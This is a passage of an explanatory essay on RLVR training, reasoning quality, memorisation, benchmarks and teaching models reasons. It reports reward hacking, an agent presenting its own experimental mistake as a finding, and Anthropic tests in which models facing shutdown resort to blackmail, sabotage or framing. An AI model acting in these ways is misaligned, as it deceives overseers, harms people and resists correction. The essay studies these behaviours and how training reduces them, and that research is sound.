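In RLVR the final answer is the indicator, and training can distort its relation to good reasoning in a similar way. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. Hou and colleagues used eight attempts per question. The advantage of attempt $i$, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

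$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $G$ is the number of attempts. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
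|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer a correct attempt is, the more strongly training reinforces it, but every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The rollout that wrongly counted 1 as a prime still reached 77 because it also lost 1 in the addition. If it is one of two correct attempts, training reinforces both mistakes with an advantage of +1.73. An attempt that listed the right primes but made a mistake in the last addition gets −0.58 on every token, including those in the correct list.

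Rewarding only the final answer sometimes rewards unsound reasoning, but this is partly offset over many attempts because mistakes usually lead to wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that RLVR therefore encourages sound reasoning without checking it. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the unsound ones. Half of all attempts are then correct, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. Sound attempts average 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and unsound ones average −0.8.

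Rewarding only the final answer teaches sound reasoning only if sound reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer. If a shortcut gets there just as often, the reward doesn't favor the sound method. On a very hard question, all of the model's attempts may be unsound, and then any reward goes to an attempt that reached the right answer by luck.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

There is some evidence that models trained this way can reach correct answers through poor reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined attempts with correct final answers on 100 questions from each of several groups. The reasoning was better on questions that the model had found easy before training. On the hard questions that it failed to learn, the reasoning stayed poor throughout training. In one attempt, the model analysed the problem correctly, made serious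 mistakes when working through the cases, and still got the right answer. Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored the reasoning, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Even correct reasoning can be unnecessary. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off after each token and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.9 both with no reasoning and with all of it, the reasoning made no difference. The researchers also removed the answer from the reasoning and checked whether a second model reached the same conclusion with and without seeing the question.

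Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). After training, the model's answers depended less on its reasoning in 19 of them, and in 17 the reasoning was less sufficient for a second model to reach the answer. In geometry, the model tended to write out slopes and equations that it then used. In puzzles about rearranging a matrix, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Where reasoning scored low on both measures, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

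Some of these puzzles may be easy enough to solve without written reasoning, like 7 × 8 for a pupil who knows the tables. The pupil's written working could be correct but have nothing to do with how they got 56. Similar reasoning from a model would mislead anyone who reads it to find out how the model reached its answer. Yu and colleagues largely fixed this either by fine-tuning the model on a few good solutions before RLVR, or by adding rewards for reasoning that the answer depended on and that another model could follow. The added rewards did not reduce accuracy.

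### Grading the steps

A more direct remedy is to mark the steps as well as the answer, as mathematics teachers often do. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that, on school math word problems, rewarding final answers produced about as many right answers as grading the steps. But getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps, or a grader that had learned to imitate that feedback. With their best method, 3.4% of right answers had mistakes in the reasoning, compared with 14% for the best earlier method.

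A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When it chose among many finished solutions to a problem, its choice was correct 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained on final answers. They did not use the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions.

More recent work has included step grades in the reward. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that this improved reasoning and reduced reward hacking, where a model gets the reward without doing what it was meant to do. They used artificial word problems for which a program could check every step. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models trained only on step rewards solved 64% of test problems, up from 33% before training, but they became wordy.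 A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward produced the highest share of logically valid solutions, though that share was only 60%.

For most problems, no program can check every step, so a person or another model has to. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested how well leading models check steps. When a flawed solution ended in a wrong answer, they gave it full marks at most 2.6% of the time. When it ended in the right answer, they gave it full marks between 16.6% of the time (Claude Fable 5) and 74.8% of the time (OpenAI's o1). The flaws may have been harder to spot in solutions that came out right, but a correct answer probably also makes a grader less suspicious. If so, step grading by models is least reliable for flawed solutions with right answers, where RLVR needs it most because checking the final answer doesn't catch the flaws.

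A grader that compares each step with a reference solution may mark the model down for a valid method that the reference does not use. This brings back some of the rigidity of SFT, or of a teacher who checks a recitation against the book. A grader that judges whether each step follows from the ones before it avoids this problem, but it needs to understand the subject better.

### New methods or more reliable old ones?

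Even when the reasoning is sound, RLVR may only make a model better at using methods it already had. To test this, researchers compare models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, because $1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92$.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their starting models on the first attempt, but solved fewer problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt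 accuracy on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. The starting models also gave high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. RLVR seemed to make some of the solutions a model could already produce more likely and others less likely, whereas copying a stronger model's solutions enabled a model to solve new problems.

One objection to Yue's results is that a model with hundreds of attempts can guess the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that RLVR helped at every number of attempts. But guessing can't explain all of Yue's results. Yue and colleagues read a starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest questions it had solved from a set of school word problems, and found at least one sound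 solution for 24 of them. The pattern in Yue's results also appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard.

A stronger reply is that the result depends on what the model practises. Zhang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems of that length, RL improved first attempts but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised the share of harder problems solved within 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. An attempt counted as correct only if every step was right.

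Results from larger models also vary:

- **Gradually harder problems.** *h1* (2025) used RL on increasingly long chains of word problems. The trained model beat its starting model on still longer chains, even with 128 attempts each.
- **Longer training.** *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) continued for 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped, and accuracy rose from 30% to 41%. In a separate test of 29 problems that a model got right only after RL, its starting model could solve every one within 64 attempts.
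- **Formal descriptions of programs.** In *AuXSpec* (2026), RL raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 85.7% to 96.3%. Only the trained model solved 33 of the problems, and only the starting model solved one.
- **Searching for information.** After three rounds of RL in *KARL* (2026), a search agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with 16. Yue's starting models often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.
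- **Unfamiliar strategies.** In *OMEGA* (2025), RL raised accuracy on one geometry skill from 13% by nearly 70 points. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) attributes the disagreement to differences in whether the starting model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, RL mainly makes success more reliable. If it can carry out the steps but rarely combines them, RL can teach it to do so, provided some attempts succeed. In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered every step could still fail to improve because they never produced a complete solution. A small amount of supervised practice at combining steps fixed this.

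When every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero, so RL gives the model nothing to learn from. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it to copy a teacher's solutions, and then used RL. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than at the start, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The improvement came from copying and RL together, so it isn't evidence for RL alone.

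The evidence suggests that RLVR mostly makes existing methods more reliable on familiar kinds of problem, and can teach new combinations of steps when practice problems are slightly too hard for the model. It is less clear whether RLVR often produces methods with no basis in the starting model. Greater reliability is also a kind of learning, since a pupil who solves a problem once in 100 tries doesn't yet know how to do it.

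### Random rewards

Another result from 2025 makes it harder to tell what the reward is teaching. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models trained the same way improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training and found the same difference between Qwen and Llama.

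With random rewards, good and bad attempts have the same average advantage, so the rewards can't teach the model which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations for why models can improve anyway. GRPO's limit on how far each update can move the model may favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. The model may also have seen the test problems in pretraining. Other researchers think the limit has too little effect to matter and credit the strength of the starting model, because they saw gains outside the Qwen family too.

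*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that the starting model matters. A later pretraining snapshot changed more than an earlier one when both learned from identical attempts with identical random rewards. Training a model on meaningless strings of tokens also gave sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction alone may have brought out useful behaviour that random updates could then strengthen. Some gains may come merely from presenting answers properly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that, on a newer set of problems, answers to the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

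Correct rewards still did better than random ones, so they aren't useless. But a higher score after RLVR is weak evidence that the model has learned to reason unless researchers show that random rewards don't produce a similar gain. Schools have the same kind of problem when scores rise because pupils have got used to the test's format.

### Why right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing

Marking only the final answer also encourages a model to guess when it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues compared models to students facing a hard exam question. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Even a guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average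 than "I don't know".

OpenAI illustrated the effect with results on short factual questions. Its o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranked by right answers alone, o4-mini would be slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model how confident it should be before it answers and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and the expected score from answering is

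$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points from answering, while one that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should say that it doesn't know. The American SAT used to have a milder rule of this kind. It deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so a blind guess gained nothing on average.

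Their proposal was mainly about the tests that developers use to compare models, but the same calculation applies to rewards in training. Suppose that in eight attempts at an obscure question, a model guesses right once, guesses wrong six times and says "I don't know" once. Under ordinary RLVR, the correct guess gets +2.65, while "I don't know" gets −0.38, the same as each wrong guess. If each wrong guess loses 3 points, "I don't know" gets +1.38 and each wrong guess gets −0.57. The correct guess still gets +2.03, but the seven guesses now average −0.20, so training discourages guessing overall.

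## How can recall be told apart from competence in a trained model?

A right answer earns the same mark whether a model remembered it or worked it out. Suppose a widely copied puzzle is to find the largest rectangular area that 40 metres of fence can enclose. The answer is 100 square metres, from a square with 10-metre sides. A model that has stored "100" will pass, and so will one that has stored the rule "make it a square". If the fence is 60 metres long, the answer becomes 225, so the first model fails but the second still passes. The second fails when a wall forms one side and the 40 metres of fence only have to cover the other three, because a square then encloses about 178 square metres, while a rectangle of 20 by 10 metres encloses 200.

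Developers can also raise a score without training on the test questions. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said he suspected that companies take inspiration from well-known tests when they choose tasks for reinforcement learning, because they want good results when they release a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to preparing a high-school student specifically for the SAT. Like the pupils in the district Koretz studied, a model trained this way may have a real skill that carries over poorly to other tests of the same subject.

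Low scores can mislead too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-mark models' answers and found that leading physics benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) had faulty marking and that the best models were already close to full marks. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI looked at eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

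### Changed numbers and changed premises

The simplest check is to alter known questions and see whether the score falls. Two 2024 experiments based on GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, made this approach popular. In one, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets.

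For *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers they could change. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed, and some fell by as much as 65% when the researchers added a clause irrelevant to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

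Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. But in school problems nearly every number matters, so a pupil used to such problems might also subtract the five. The mistake shows that a model is relying on a habit, which isn't the same as having memorised the answer.

Changing a premise tests whether a model has memorised a method. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made two versions of 279 hard competition problems. The original method still worked on the first version but failed on the second. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the second version than on the first. Some of that drop may be because the second version is harder, since the new method is often longer.

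By 2026, school problems had become too easy to separate the leading models, and researchers were making test problems by altering published research instead. *PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems in which a model must derive published results in theoretical physics and 43 in which it must analyse what happens under changed conditions. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 physics problems from specialists. Many of these specialists took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

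One of these problems concerns a model of a black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper solves a similar problem in five. To solve it, a physicist would find the paper, rework the equations for four dimensions, and write a program that can solve them despite their bad behaviour at the end points. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. When Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 attempted it with web access, both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem, using starting data from the relevant paper instead of the data given in the question. It didn't make that mistake without web access, so the mistake came from reading the paper and not from anything stored in training.

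So recent models can still apply a known result where it doesn't fit, though the best ones seldom do. A steady score on altered questions shows that a model hasn't just stored the answers. It doesn't rule out narrow practice. Sutskever's first student would do very well on altered contest problems, and a developer can generate thousands of variations for training as easily as a tester can.

### Checking for leaked questions

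A more direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers can do this, but an exact search misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't see the data.

Outsiders can look for signs in a model's behaviour that it has memorised test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which repeated the experiment with random rewards, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in a popular set of 500 mathematics problems. The model reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, but never did so with questions from a test published after its release. This is strong evidence that the older questions had leaked into its training data, because the ending of a word problem contains arbitrary names and numbers that mathematical skill could not supply.

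Evidence that a model saw a question in training doesn't prove that it needed to see it to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that models that gave GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems in GSM1k, but the relationship was moderate, and even those models could solve many of the new problems.

Leaks also affect current models. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published in November 2026, tested Anthropic's strongest public model on coding tasks taken from real software. The company, which sells security tools, excluded 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the fix published by the software's maintainers. It found much more recall than in earlier versions. After the exclusions, 64.8% of the solutions worked and 36.9% passed the security tests, the same security score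 as the previous model. A recalled fix is as good as any other for someone who just wants the bug fixed, but it doesn't show a tester how the model would deal with a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Leaks matter less when the answer isn't public. As far as Chandra and colleagues knew, none of the answers to their 50 problems was publicly available when they ran the tests. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. Nearly all the answers were numbers that a model was very unlikely to guess, so wrong reasoning was much less likely to produce a right answer than on a multiple-choice test.

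Researchers tested five agents, each a model with software that let it write and run programs. Every agent attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra made 50 attempts with web search. The researchers at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the experts' solutions contained subtle errors. After the experts corrected their solutions, the model's answers matched in every one of these cases. A model that had only stored the experts' work would have repeated their errors.

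The only problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved that one either. Without web search it failed three more, two of them because it wrongly declared them impossible. GLM did better without web search mainly because, with it, an early sign error spoiled the later answers in a set of linked problems. Each agent was run only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

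The second column also contains good evidence of recall. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, which in most cases the researchers didn't supply. Chandra and colleagues say that a human couldn't understand the notation in one problem without looking up a background paper. Since the agents did nearly as well without the web, they must have memorised a large part of the physics literature.

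These models therefore used recall and competence together. They remembered a formula and correctly adapted it to a case it didn't cover, much as a physicist who knew every paper would. Karpicke and Blunt's students did something similar on a small scale when they used remembered facts to answer questions the text had not answered.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers leaked to a developer. They also describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result, so the kind of work was familiar even though the answers were new.

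### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics avoid both weaknesses. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* quotes the writer Ted Chiang's description of language models as a "blurry JPEG" of the web, a compressed copy that has lost detail. Such a copy can't contain a proof that was missing from the web.

Chandra and colleagues list several open problems that AI agents had solved by October 2026. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. It asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down after starting from a smooth flow, and OpenAI's proof shows that they can. Another was a conjecture about percolation on an infinite grid, where each link is open with the same probability. Above a critical probability, the open links form an infinite connected cluster. The agents proved the conjecture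 that no such cluster exists at exactly the critical probability. Some people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise, so they can't have supplied the main ideas.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is an especially good example of competence, because a model that only repeated what experts had written would have kept to the hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every choice for 50 variables means checking about a quadrillion of them. According to the hypothesis, the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the method, and many published results assumed this was true. Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's system found a faster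 method and a computer checked the proof. Anthropic also posted a refutation and reported that its model had found the central algorithm with no human input.

The doubts about rewarding only the final answer also don't apply to these proofs. A proof checker such as Lean checks each step, so it rejects a proof that reaches a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning.

A new proof can consist largely of known techniques. Mathematicians mostly work that way too, so this doesn't count against the model, but it makes a proof weak evidence about how much of the model's skill is recall of techniques. A proof also doesn't show how reliable the model is. If a model finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts, a checker can discard the other 9,999, and readers see only the success. Readers also can't tell from the finished proof whether the ability came from pretraining, from copying good solutions or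 from RLVR. Finding out would take controlled training runs or an analysis of the network's internals, like the one that revealed the rotation rule for addition, and a frontier model is far larger than that network.

### Work that has no answer key

Mathematics and physics calculations suit current training unusually well because developers can check the results automatically and give the model endless practice. Chandra and colleagues point out that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, where researchers have to choose a good question before they can calculate anything. In their experience, when a problem proved too hard, agents were poor at replacing it with an easier one that was just as interesting. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents focused on details that people might find dull. The researchers admit that they can't quantify these impressions.

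Epoch AI has measured something similar by giving models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks. Hong and colleagues report that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected.

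A failure by GPT-6 Astra shows how running an experiment differs from answering a test question. When asked to run a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Each step was within its ability, but it didn't check whether a surprising result might be its own mistake.

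In a second round in November 2026, which Hong describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference that doesn't appear in Epoch's index of benchmark scores, where the two are about level. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

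The finding that no model passed a single task is weaker evidence of incompetence than it seems. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks once models can do them, models will always look incapable on the ones that remain. The employees also know Epoch's habits and standards, which a capable newcomer would need time to learn.

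The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The first four figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the rest come from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Fable 5.2.

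| Model | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index began, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety improved the software around the models between its first and second rounds, which explains part of the rise. Developers may also have added similar projects to their training. But after a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, it is hard to argue that the early failures reflected a fixed limit on what this kind of training can produce. Fable 5.2 still did worse than the professional on most projects.

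### Do models generalise far worse than people?

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this obvious. Patel suggested that the claim raised two questions: why models need so much more data than people, and why it is so much harder to teach them what we want. Sutskever added a third difference, which is that people's robustness is "staggering".

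If the claim is about the range of new problems a model can solve, the evidence from 2026 goes against it for clearly stated problems with checkable answers. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. Professionals are still ahead on open-ended work, but their lead shrank quickly during the year. The mistakes in Epoch's tests do resemble the lack of robustness that Sutskever described.

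None of these results shows how much practice the models needed. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. At three-quarters of a word per token, a pretraining run of 25 trillion tokens covers more than 80,000 times as many. A model learns far more subjects than any one person does, so the gap for a single subject is smaller, but it is probably still very large.

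Sutskever considered whether evolution could explain the difference. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, perhaps because we inherited excellent vision from our ancestors. He thought evolution was a much less likely explanation for our ability in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have prepared us, and concluded that people may have a better way of learning. His argument is about learning efficiency, so showing that a model can solve more problems would not refute it.

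The closest thing to a test of efficiency is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. So within a new game, a model can now learn from about as little experience as people do. The comparison with older models is less certain because, according to MindStudio, GPT-6 Astra had an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, and the older models didn't. The foundation cautioned that a near-perfect score isn't proof of general intelligence.

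Learning a game this way also differs from training, because playing doesn't change the model's parameters. GPT-6 Astra may have needed an enormous amount of practice before it could learn games quickly. To test Sutskever's claim about efficiency directly, researchers would have to train a model and teach a group of people with the same small amount of material, in a subject new to both, and then compare how they do on problems the material didn't cover.

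## Does teaching reasons work better than drilling the right behaviour?

A model has to behave well in situations its training did not cover, just as a student has to solve unfamiliar problems. A developer can show the model thousands of examples of the right behaviour, with or without teaching it why that behaviour is right. Research on worked examples gives some reason to expect the explanations to help, because students who explain each step to themselves tend to learn more.

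### Explaining each step to oneself

In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues had college students study chapters of a physics textbook and talk aloud as they read the worked examples. Students who then did well at solving problems had given an average of 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for those who did badly, according to *Self-Explanation*, an article for people who design workplace training.

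The good students often explained when a step applies. Suppose an example uses the fact that the forces on a hanging block add up to zero. A student who works out that this is because the block isn't accelerating will know not to use the step for a block in a lift that is speeding up, but one who only copies the equation may not.

The study had only eight students, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper. It also couldn't show that explaining caused the learning, since students who understood more physics may have had more to say. Experiments that prompt only some students to explain are better evidence. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, combined 69 results from such experiments, with 5,917 participants, and found that the prompted students did better by 0.55 standard deviations on average. The average was 0.79 for studying text but only 0.36 for studying worked examples,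 according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023).

Some of this benefit may come from extra study time. In one experiment that Bisra describes, eighth-graders who explained each line of a text about blood circulation learned more than those who read each line twice, but they also spent about an hour longer on it. When other researchers gave a comparison group extra mathematics problems to fill the time, it did about as well as the group that explained. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) reports small to moderate gains straight after the lesson, with weaker evidence from classrooms.

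Students who explain a step also gain information that the others lack. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that they might have learned just as much if someone had given them the explanation. Bisra found that self-explanation beat supplied explanations by 0.35 standard deviations, so producing the explanation seems to help in itself. Developers who train a model on text containing reasons are supplying the explanations, so the research on students supports that practice only indirectly.

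### Anthropic's blackmail tests

OpenAI researchers took an early step towards teaching reasons in 2024 with deliberative alignment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* as training a model to reason through a written safety policy before answering, using both supervised examples and reinforcement learning. If asked how to pick a lock, the model would work out which part of the policy applies before deciding how much to help. The method improved behaviour in safety situations outside the training data.

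*Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), compared teaching reasons with drilling behaviour more directly. It started from tests in which a model works as an agent for a fictional company and can achieve its goal by acting unethically. The scenario might reveal, for example, that an engineer is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

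The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, telling the assistant, for instance, to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty. In these responses the assistant still resisted, but it also discussed its values and why the unethical option was wrong. The researchers removed the extra instructions before training the model on the new responses.

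| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations giving advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model has nothing to gain. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more often without human approval. Claude asks why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Training on these conversations matched the result of training on a set 28 times as large.

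Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment kept out of training, but the model trained on advice did better on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such scenarios and hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The school district whose scores rose only on its official test had a similar problem.

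The difference between 15% and 3% is strong evidence that training on the right action alone worked poorly. But it doesn't quite isolate the effect of including reasons, because the new responses may also have differed in tone, care and general quality.

### One set of cheese preferences, two explanations

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) kept the examples of behaviour the same and changed only the explanation. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about how the model is meant to behave, during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. One copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie".

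The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models had the same cheese statements and both had read documents about the preferences, so the difference must come from what the documents said.

However, the documents also stated which value each model was supposed to hold, so a model could have picked up the value without using it as a reason for anything. Li and colleagues checked this by leaving out the cheese training. The models then showed the values less strongly, so the examples and the explanation worked together. The experiment shows that the choice of reason affects how a model generalises, but it did not test documents that give no reason.

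A more realistic experiment used a scenario like Anthropic's, in which an email agent discovers that it may be replaced. Training on the documents and then on conversations cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, cut it only to 48% and 14%. Li and colleagues based this comparison on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, so it doesn't test the full method. With up to 80,000 training examples, Qwen3-32B's misbehaviour rate also fell close to zero without the documents, so for that model the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

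Li and colleagues also compared giving reasons with giving more detailed rules. They wrote one document with five rules, a second that explained the values behind them, and a third of the same length as the second that added more specific rules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at stopping the model from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. In Qwen3, the difference was very small, as the rate fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules.

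### Rewarding good behaviour directly

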